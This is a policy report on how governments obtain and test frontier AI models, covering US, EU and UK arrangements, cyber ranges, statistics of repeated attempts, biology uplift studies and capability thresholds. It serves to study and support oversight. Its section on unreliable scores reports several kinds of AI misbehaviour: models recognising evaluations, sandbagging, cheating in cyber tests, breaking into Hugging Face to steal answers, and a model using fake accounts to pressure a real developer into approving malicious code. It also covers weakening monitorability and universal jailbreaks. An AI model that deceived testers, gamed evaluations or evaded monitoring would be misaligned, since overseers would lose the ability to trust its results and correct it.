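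CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the framework. By then, prominent organisations on the left and right had asked for its release in a joint letter, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, later declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement.

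It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and an enemy could learn which abilities worry American officials most. These risks don't apply to disclosing the length of the access period, the kind of access or how officials choose trusted partners. Secrecy about how partners are chosen has caused trouble even for companies that want to take part. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the trusted partner programme is highly sought after and that how it works is unclear to outsiders.

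The August terms may no longer be the latest, because on September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

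### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up and change. NIST says it drafted CAISI's agreements to be flexible enough to respond to further advances in AI. Voluntary agreements can also give testers more help than a legal demand would, because a cooperative developer may go beyond the minimum by lending its engineers, building special versions of a model and explaining odd results.

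Companies also benefit from giving governments access, because government testers can find security flaws before criminals do. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security as a result of evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. CyberScoop describes one case in which researchers combined software flaws with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent half the time.

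The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, identifies three possible gaps in the order's approach. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results. This gives a company with something worrying to hide a reason not to take part.

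The first gap is probably small for now for the biggest American developers, which already have agreements with CAISI and strong reasons to want good relations with the White House. It is much larger for foreign developers and for small companies that officials haven't thought to approach. The second gap already exists, because the order defines covered models only by their cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. CAISI's agreements could still apply to it, since they extend to national security risks in general.

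Congress could make testing compulsory. One pending bill would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the research service. The administration has already moved away from a purely voluntary approach to security incidents. Its AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

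### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check whether the provider is complying with the Act when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline for providing access.

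Since August 2, 2026, a provider that refuses access has risked the same fines as for breaking the other general-purpose rules, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

It is less clear how well the power works before release. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models at that stage, but a provider could contest an early request by citing the Act's exemption for work done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's powers apply to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, so a developer that keeps its most capable model off the European market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might argue that they don't cover that model.

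### ENISA's two waits

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos but got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on September 3, 2026. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that officials had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access. OpenAI had just shared a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 with EU authorities. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that month, calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but ENISA got access only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

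The Next Web seems to overstate the case when it calls this one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was designed to create. Article 92 gives its powers to the Commission and the AI Office, not to ENISA, and The Next Web describes the Mythos access as voluntary. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new powers made a difference. Anthropic's delay also may not have been entirely its own choice, since Schaefer reported in May that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds.

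Even in the faster case, access came too late to inform a decision about release, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. In the slower case, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete would have slightly more than doubled while ENISA waited, at the pace UK AISI estimated in February. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare ENISA's eventual results with anyone else's.

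### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is now studying the most extensive kind of access, called "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, invites experts to a workshop on it in January 2027. Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They might see training data, incident records, logs of internal use and models that only the company uses, and might hear about new training methods in advance. Such evaluators could have learned of Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still deciding whether to let its staff use it.

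The terms of access are still undecided. The Commission asks who should judge whether an evaluator is qualified, how long access should last, and how to settle disputes over the scope of the work. It also asks when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should then include a statement on whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share their outlook, so the workshop may cover rotating evaluators and requiring a gap before they take other jobs.

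American companies have started giving outside evaluators access without waiting for a regulator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR.

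The comparison with bank examiners is useful, but it overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't choose them or end their visit, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited. An embedded government evaluator would be more independent of the company and could alert other agencies directly. But a company might be more guarded with an official who could help to fine it than with a researcher it had chosen.

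### Britain and the American request

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but leading developers have voluntarily let it test frontier models before release since its creation in 2023. Its technical reputation got Britain access to Anthropic's Mythos before the EU, despite the EU's legal powers. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be limiting the model to the best outside testers, and contrasted the institute's "proven track record" with the EU AI Office, an unknown quantity.

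It did not protect that access from a change in US policy. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September and gave it only to a set of American organisations. On September 24, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) relays the Politico report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

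The aim, according to an unnamed senior official who spoke to Politico, was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies." The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

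The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with what happened in April. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview about a week before Axios reported that CAISI was testing the model, though CAISI may have started earlier. The security argument has some force, because each extra group of testers adds a risk that a model or its findings will leak. But UK AISI is among the most experienced government testers in the world, and keeping it out until the Americans finish removes a check on the American results when a mistake would be easiest to correct.

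On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, so developers could again give the institute early access. When the Straits Times carried the story the next day, neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to Reuters. If the report is right, Britain can again ask for early access to a model, but getting it still depends on the developer agreeing and Washington not objecting again.

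### Sharing results between governments

The easiest way for governments to share what they find is to test together. CAISI and UK AISI did this in 2025 with systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Joint testers can compare methods while they work and find out why their results differ, which is hard to do from two finished reports. Within the US government, CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies who can take part in evaluations and comment on them. A group like this could have helped CISA in April, when it had no access to Mythos Preview.

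Sharing the results afterwards is harder, because a developer's nondisclosure terms may forbid it and the US benchmarking process for cyber ability is classified. American officials could warn an ally that a model is dangerous but be unable to explain how they know. According to Axios, it was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the US framework.

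Larger groups of countries have found it easier to test models that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members included Japan, Kenya and Singapore, ran its first joint exercise in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Such exercises help members agree on methods and train their staff, but members learn nothing from them about unreleased closed models.

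### Countries without access

A government that can't get a model early can still prepare. It can read other institutes' published results and test the model as a customer on release day. It can also install the software fixes that come out of projects like Glasswing, which protect users in every country once a software maker publishes them. Installing these fixes may do the most good against cyberattacks, and it requires no access to the model. But the fixes don't protect a country's own specialised software, such as the ageing systems in European banks, which no foreign partner is likely to check.

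Some European politicians want the EU to develop its own frontier models. Schaefer notes that Mistral and other European companies lag far behind American ones in model development and data centre funding. Even if they caught up, officials would still need access to American models, because attackers could use those too.

Smaller countries could improve their chances of early access by pooling testers and secure computers, so that a developer has to deal with only one team and protect one site. A joint request from several countries would also carry more weight with a developer that wants to sell in all of them. The countries would still have to persuade the US government if the developer were American.

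## Testing what a model can do

In a capability evaluation, testers turn a broad worry into a question they can answer by measurement. "Could this model help criminals attack a power company?" is too vague because it doesn't specify who the criminals are, what help they need or how much damage would count. Testers narrow the question in steps, and their choices can raise or lower the final score.

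### From a harm to a test

Testers first describe the harm, including who the attacker is and what that person already has. UK AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over. For this test, UK AISI assumed that the attacker was already inside a small, weakly defended network and wanted control of all of it, so the test doesn't measure how well a model can break into a network.

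Testers then break the harmful activity into tasks that they can score separately. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, has 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of them and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16, according to the AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, so counting only finished attacks would have given it the same score as a model that can't hack at all.

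Counting steps also helps explain why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps of the attack right and can't retry any. If it succeeds at 90% of steps, it will finish the attack about 3% of the time (0.90^32). If it succeeds at 99%, it will finish about 72% of the time. Real models can often retry a step, so their completion rate should rise more gradually. But an official who looks only at finished attacks may miss most of the improvement that comes before a model first finishes one.

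Governments next choose whether to use an existing test or build their own. A public benchmark is cheap, and anyone can compare scores on it, but the answers may have been in a model's training data. A private test avoids this problem, but it takes specialists to build, and outsiders can't easily check it.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers turn off refusals if the developer allows it, try different instructions, and give the model tools such as a command line. They also put it in a scaffold, software that returns the result of each action to the model before it takes the next one. Testers should tune this setup on practice tasks and measure performance on new ones, because otherwise the setup may work only on the test. How far they should go depends on the attacker they have in mind, since a petty criminal is unlikely to retrain a model but a hostile state might. AISI noted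 in July 2025 that small changes in method had greatly changed the results of earlier testing exercises.

Finally, testers compare the model's score with those of people and earlier models, and report how uncertain that score is. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

### Hacking: from puzzles to whole networks

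UK AISI's shorter tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence. So the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one called Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed the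 range.

By then, these ranges were becoming too easy for the best models, so UK AISI built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. The designers had planted a way through the older ranges. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's design went through a security review and that the range has no intentionally planted route, so a model has to find one the designers did not intend.

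AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

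The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is roughly the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced it.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
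| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten runs are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 would still occur about 37% of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved. On Zero Energy, by contrast, chance can't plausibly explain why one model never succeeds and another succeeds 12 times out of 12.

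### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent runs is:

(1 − p)^n

A short test can miss a capability that an attacker could use by trying repeatedly. If a model completes an attack once in 20 attempts on average, a ten-run test will record no success 60% of the time (0.95^10). An attacker who makes 50 attempts with the same model will succeed at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50).

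The next table shows what testers can conclude if every run fails. The third column gives the highest success rate they can't rule out with 95% confidence, and the last gives the chance that, at that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

| Runs, all failures | Chance of missing a 1-in-20 ability | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
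| 10 | 60% | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% | 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 92% |
| 299 | Almost none | 1% | 39% |
| 2,900 | Almost none | 0.1% | 5% |

If a model succeeds at a task once in every 20 runs on average, 59 runs are enough for testers to be fairly sure of seeing at least one success. To show that an attacker with 50 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 2,900 runs without a success, or 58 for each attempt. At $50 a run, 59 runs would cost about $3,000 and 2,900 runs about $145,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since $50 was the cost of the quickest success and a failing model often keeps working until it reaches its limit. An agency could afford this for one test, but could hardly afford it for every test of every version of a model.

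Other methods require fewer resources. If a model always fails at the same step, testers can start the model just before that step and repeat only the difficult part several hundred times. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues testing where uncertainty is high.

The formula is accurate only if attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A model that lacks an essential piece of knowledge may fail on the fiftieth attempt for the same reason as on the first. Repeated attempts are also riskier or slower in some fields than in others. Someone attacking an unmonitored network can try many times and will know at once when an attempt works, but on a monitored network each failure may raise an alarm. In a biology laboratory, an attempt can take weeks. The number of test runs should reflect how many tries a real attacker would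 get, which is one reason to describe the attacker before designing the test.

### How long each attempt should run

Testers also have to decide how much computing to allow for each attempt. A billion tokens is enough for 400 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each or 10 attempts of 100 million. For The Last Ones, the 400 short attempts would be a waste of money, because no model that UK AISI tested finished the range with a limit below 30 million tokens.

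AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured how much the token limit affects test results. On the institute's shorter hacking tasks, the best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when they had 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when they had 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the set took 12 hours when the institute described the set in May. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. The higher limit also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

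The longer a task would take a skilled person, the more computing a model needs to do it. In data from UK AISI and METR, models used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed limit on computing therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

The remedy is to raise the token limit until the score stops rising, and to report the score at each limit. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Extra tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit, probably because a model can't check whether its advice would cure a patient the way it can check whether its code runs. For a long test like The Last Ones,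 an agency with limited funds should probably use a few long runs to find a sufficient limit, then spend what is left on more runs at that limit.

### Biology: people with and without a model

Software can attack a simulated network by itself, but making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, so question-and-answer tests measure only part of the danger. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* relays the institute's December 2025 finding that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level. That finding does not establish whether a beginner can use the knowledge.

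A human uplift study is designed to measure how much access to a model helps people do a task. Researchers recruit people with a known level of training and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and a model. Graders who don't know which group a person belongs to then score the work. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

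Early studies looked at written answers and plans. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. In May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out a serious danger and released the model with stronger safeguards.

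People with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a study in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work between June and August 2025. Their tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of building a virus. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Overall, models made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

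The percentages for the full sequence correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. If a model doubled a beginner's chance of completing the sequence from 6.6% to 13.2%, the standard formula shows that researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times as many people as took part, and researchers would have to train, supervise and equip all of them for weeks. Developers would have replaced the models by the time the results were ready, as they have already replaced those that Hong and colleagues tested. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

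This makes biology the hardest of the three fields for a government to test on a deadline. In the few weeks before a release, testers can ask the model difficult questions, have experts grade its plans, and run a small uplift study on paper. A full laboratory trial can only check afterwards how well those quick tests predict success in the lab. Some biological work is digital and so quicker to test. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could re-create specialised biological AI tools from limited information, which matters if a government relies on restricting access to those tools.

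### AI research: how long a task a model can complete

For AI research, the most widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then record which tasks a model completes. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so they fit a curve of this form:

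chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of 2 hours and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 5 minutes, so a headline horizon means little without the success rate it is based on. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may take much less time.

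In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Progress has since been faster. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute used METR's results for models since late 2024 to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. The hacking estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

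Individual estimates for frontier models are much less precise. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the set. A government could not base a fine distinction on an estimate this uncertain.

The tasks are also easier to score than most research. A program either passes its checks or fails them, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an odd result is a discovery or a mistake. RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, is closer to real research. It gave people and models the same seven problems in AI research engineering. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored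 about twice as high as the agents, because they kept improving while the agents levelled off.

In July 2026, METR (2026) still considered this pattern accurate for most tasks but said it could change. UK AISI's finding that newer models gain more from additional computing suggests that it may already be changing. A government worried about automated AI research can arguably learn more from the point at which agents stop improving than from their score after two hours. Testers can find that point by plotting the scores of people and agents against their costs, which must be in a common unit such as dollars.

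### Why a low score may be wrong

Sometimes the test is faulty. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of test runs and found that models sometimes refused and tools sometimes did not work properly. A model that fails because its command line crashed gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Testers have to read at least some of the transcripts to tell these cases apart, and the transcript of a long run can fill dozens of pages or more.

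A test is saturated when models do too well for it to measure their full ability. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of UK AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. From then on, those tasks could set only a lower bound on the ability of a model that good. The institute kept the low limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, six tasks provide little evidence for judging the most capable models.

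A model that recognises the test is harder to correct for. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In April 2026, UK AISI found that an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, could name the institute and identify one of the human operators.

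A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test measures behaviour, because the model may behave better when it detects one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a UK AISI cyber evaluation to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. A government can't settle such a question just by repeating the same test.

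A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published an exercise in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. The second team used ten methods but could not identify the models reliably. The most promising method was to train a model briefly on correct answers, which brought back the hidden ability. But this sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. A model that learned to sandbag by itself, rather than being deliberately trained to, might also behave differently.

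But whatever caused that rise, it helps a government learn what the model can do, because an attacker who retrained the model might get the same improvement. Testers who can't train a model have to rely more on reading its reasoning and watching for suspicious patterns, such as failing easy tasks while passing hard ones. That may get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 2 that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

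### Why a high score may overstate the danger

Zero Energy was more realistic than the older ranges, but it still had no security team watching. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. Without either advantage, a model might take longer, raise an alarm or fail. UK AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and rapid response to its ranges.

Models also cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a forgotten file, its score will overstate the skill the task was meant to measure. But cheating can also be evidence of ability. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers, they invalidated the test but showed that they could break into a real company's systems.

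Another reason for caution is that crimes require more than technical skill. An attacker also needs a target, a way to collect the money and a way to avoid arrest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out in the spring that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* likewise reported that UK AISI had found the two models at a similar level. These results showed that Anthropic's model was less exceptional than its announcement suggested, but they also meant that two companies had models with this level of cyber capability.

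Records of real attacks offer a partial check. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers, often using cheap open models, were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than the new kinds of flaw that had made Mythos Preview famous.

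The high scores in April gave several months' warning that attacks would increase, but they were a poor guide to the form the increase would take. Real networks can also be easier to attack than a carefully designed test range. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

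### Testing safeguards is a different job

Testers prefer to measure a model's abilities with its safeguards off. UK AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the public should not expect the same results from the released versions. To test the safeguards themselves, testers leave them on and try to defeat them, to find out how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get dangerous help from the model and whether the company would notice.

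The results of the two kinds of test can move in opposite directions. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the time institute staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That was about a 40-fold improvement, made while the models were becoming more capable. Staff could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

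Once someone finds a jailbreak, other attackers can reuse it until the developer blocks it. If an expert spends ten hours finding one and shares it with 100 people, the average time spent is six minutes per person. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard score can therefore go out of date faster than a capability score, because one new technique can lower it overnight without any change to the model.

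Officials need results from tests with the safeguards on and with them off, to learn both what customers can get a model to do and what it is capable of. If a dangerous model has strong safeguards, releasing it to ordinary customers may be acceptable, but a thief who stole its parameters could remove the safeguards. If a model can't do the dangerous task at all, the strength of its safeguards against that task hardly matters. An official who confuses the two kinds of results may mistake a refusal for a lack of skill, or take a test with the safeguards off as evidence that any customer could use the model to attack a power company.

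### What a government can test that a developer cannot

Developers can hire biologists and former hackers, but they can't lawfully hire someone to tell them nuclear weapons secrets. Without that knowledge, a company's graders might mark a dangerous answer as wrong or irrelevant, for example if a model combined published facts into a design detail that a government has kept secret for decades. Officials with security clearances can write questions about the steps that hold weapon makers back and judge whether the answers would work.

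Such questions have to stay secret, but the government can share a conclusion without the evidence behind it. In 2025 Anthropic described using a version of this approach with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency shared indicators of worrying conversations without revealing the secrets behind them, and Anthropic used the indicators to build a filter that separated harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

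Governments also know things about attackers and their targets that companies don't. A signals intelligence agency may know which tools a hostile state uses, which weaknesses in a power grid are unrepaired, and where previous attacks failed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI. Testers with this knowledge could build a copy of a real network and see whether a model gets past the point where human attackers failed.

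A government can also put unreleased models from competing companies through the same test with the same limits, which no developer could do with its rivals' models. That would make it easier to tell whether a surprising score comes from the model or from one company's unusually thorough testing. Few governments are ready to do this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical safety and evaluation.

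## Deciding that a model has crossed the line

A test score has no official consequences until someone compares it with a capability threshold. UK AISI reported that the first version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI did not have to decide whether that was too many. A government that wants to act on such a result must decide who sets the threshold, who applies it, what evidence counts and how a developer can object. The United States and the European Union have answered these questions very differently.

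### The NSA director's decision

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and to work out the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Federal Register text assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

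The phrase could mean the choice of threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Most commentators assume that the director decides on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. If the phrase covers only the threshold, the order names nobody to apply it.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, but it can't opt out of the assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about any model that the NSA can already use. But the agency can't test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, so a developer can postpone the assessment until release by staying out of the programme.

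The order includes no appeal process, and under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn that its model was close to the threshold or, if the model crossed it, why.

According to Axios, the framework that the White House showed to companies in August describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" could cover more than the cyber abilities that the order's benchmark measures. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Companies could not scan or photograph the document. The classified threshold may be much more exact, but developers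 without access to it have only this description to plan with.

### The European Commission's decision

In the EU, most models enter the legal category automatically by crossing the compute threshold, without any official judging what they can do. A provider that contests the classification has to present its arguments when it notifies the Commission. If the Commission finds them too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands.

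The Commission can formally designate a model that the compute threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026. They may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

The panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must include a contact at the provider, the relevant facts, and the panel's reasons. The panel may include information it has gathered itself, so it could presumably rely on test results published by another country's institute.

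An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part. A request for the Commission to demand documents from a provider needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The AI Office can refuse that request, and an alert doesn't bind the Commission either. The Commission can respond to an alert by demanding information, testing the model or designating it, and Article 90 sets no deadline.

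Under Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. A company whose model the Commission designated on December 1, 2026 could not ask until June 2027, and by then it would probably have a newer model to sell. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This procedure covers only designated models, not those classified by compute. Under general EU law, a company can also ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision addressed to it.

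| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | EU legislators, with updates by the Commission |
| Who applies it | Probably the NSA director | The Commission |
| Evidence | Classified tests of cyber ability | Training compute, or the Annex XIII criteria |
| How a developer can object | No route in the order | Arguments with its notification; reassessment of a designation after six months; the courts |
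| What the government must publish | Nothing | A list of models with systemic risk |

### Designations so far

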